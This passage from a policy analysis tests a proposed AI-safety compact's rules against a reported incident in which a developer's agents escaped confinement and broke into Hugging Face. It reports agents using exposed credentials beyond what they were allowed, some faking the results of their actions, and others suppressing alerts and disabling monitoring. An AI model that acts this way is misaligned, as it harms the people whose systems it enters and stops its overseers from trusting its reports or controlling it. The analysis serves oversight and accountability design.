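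These sums might deter a company from knowingly taking a risk to save a few days. They would have less effect on staff who didn't realise what the agents' messages meant. Penalties help prevent mistakes of this kind mainly by giving a company a reason to pay for monitoring and training in advance.

The panel would also be short of time. If Hugging Face complained on 21 July, the panel would have to decide by 11 August, or by 25 August with its one extension. OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August, a day after that extended deadline. METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went back twice because its first sets of data were incomplete, and it substantially revised its findings. The panel could rule quickly on the restart, which depends on one signature, but it would need a later deadline for the charges about what staff knew.

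### What followed in fact

No panel existed, so OpenAI decided most of what happened next. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. It also wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California sued in November.

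OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR praised OpenAI's openness, but OpenAI set the dates, and the seven agreed questions concerned the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation, so METR did not assess the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. An investigator appointed under the sample rules could have started with those decisions.

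OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It acknowledged that knowing its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. A compulsory investigation would reduce that pressure because the company couldn't decline the next one.

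The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. The sample rule goes further by letting the compact's office choose the investigator.

### If OpenAI had hidden the incident

If OpenAI had found the connection on 20 July and kept quiet, the concealment would probably have failed, because Hugging Face's investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server. A smaller victim with weaker security might never have noticed the attack. The compact would then depend on an evaluator inside OpenAI or on an employee who reported the matter to the compact's office.

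Under the sample rules, a member caught hiding an incident loses its whole $1 billion bond. If OpenAI expected to lose $150 million by coming forward, hiding would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery was below 15 percent. Without the reduction for members that identify themselves, that threshold would be 30 percent, so the reduction gives members more reason to come forward.

Coming forward could also expose older breaches. If the investigator found that OpenAI should have reported the May logins, its loss after the reduction would rise to $300 million and the figure would return to 30 percent. The compact could fix this by charging much less for older breaches that a member reveals during an investigation.

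A company can also disclose an incident but hold back the details. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Under the investigation rule, the panel could assume that missing records were unfavourable. It can do this only if it knows the records exist, so the daily searches should produce a numbered log that the office can inspect.

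### If OpenAI had never joined

A company outside the compact has no bond to lose and no duty to halt a run or warn anyone. Hugging Face would have to rely on the law, which fits this case poorly. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins said the law applies only if someone knowingly hacks a website, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that California's reporting duty did not cover the incident either.

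This variation is close to what really happened. OpenAI belonged to no such compact, yet it told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and published a detailed account, so a company outside a compact can behave fairly well. But OpenAI also chose the questions for the outside investigators, and another company could have chosen not to bring in investigators at all. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped confinement, and that other developers' silence didn't prove they had no such incidents. Meta has since disclosed one.

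The compact's office could still help victims of non-members by warning other companies about the type of attack and using some of the forfeited money to help a victim investigate. It couldn't make the non-member open its records.

### Gaps in the sample rules

The break-in rule doesn't specify what counts as one breach. OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that its models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services as part of the Hugging Face incident. If the panel counted each service separately, OpenAI would lose another $400 million. If it counted each of the 700 agents, the penalty would be 70 times the bond. Counting each affected owner once seems fairest, perhaps with smaller penalties where an agent only read information.

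Agents could also tamper with the records that the daily search depends on. METR found that about 7 percent of the agents whose records it reviewed had faked the results of some of their actions. The fakes it found were small tests and easy to recognise, but it couldn't rule out more convincing ones. According to Boone, California's complaint cites an OpenAI report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Members would therefore need to store a second set of records on systems that the agents can't reach.

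The stopping rule might halt too many runs. Suppose a company starts 1,000 runs a day and one in 200 causes an alert that staff can't dismiss in half an hour. The stop officer would halt five runs a day, and each would need an outside evaluator before restarting. Managers would soon press for a narrower definition of an alert. The compact could let the stop officer restart runs alone in minor cases and require the evaluator only when an agent reaches the internet or gains control of a shared system.

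The break-in rule could also discourage useful tests, much as a duty to publish bad results can. A company that never measured how well its models could hack would avoid this risk, so the compact would have to make such tests compulsory.

### Who would pay for the rules

Members would bear most of the burden, mainly through delays to their research. OpenAI wrote that its first emergency controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and later that its response had caused significant cost and delays to its frontier research. Salaries for stop officers would be small by comparison. The rules would be hardest on smaller members, because even a company with few runs needs someone on call day and night.

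Monitoring could be a moderate or large expense, depending on how thorough it is. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse about 1,300 records, or roughly $300 each. At that price, checking 10,000 records would cost $3 million, every day. A routine scan should cost far less because METR was reconstructing a complicated attack. But members would have a constant incentive to make the scan cheaper and less careful.

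The main burden on evaluators would be time. An evaluator who had to approve a restart over the 4 July weekend couldn't spend that weekend testing another company's model. The members' fees could pay for more evaluators, but at first the compact would probably draw existing ones away from other safety work.

Victims would still have to pay for their recovery up front, as Hugging Face did when it had to hire outside specialists and rebuild its security. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Under the sample rules, Hugging Face could recover the costs it could prove, but probably not the cost of new defences for everyone else, which would have to be funded by the forfeited money or the public.
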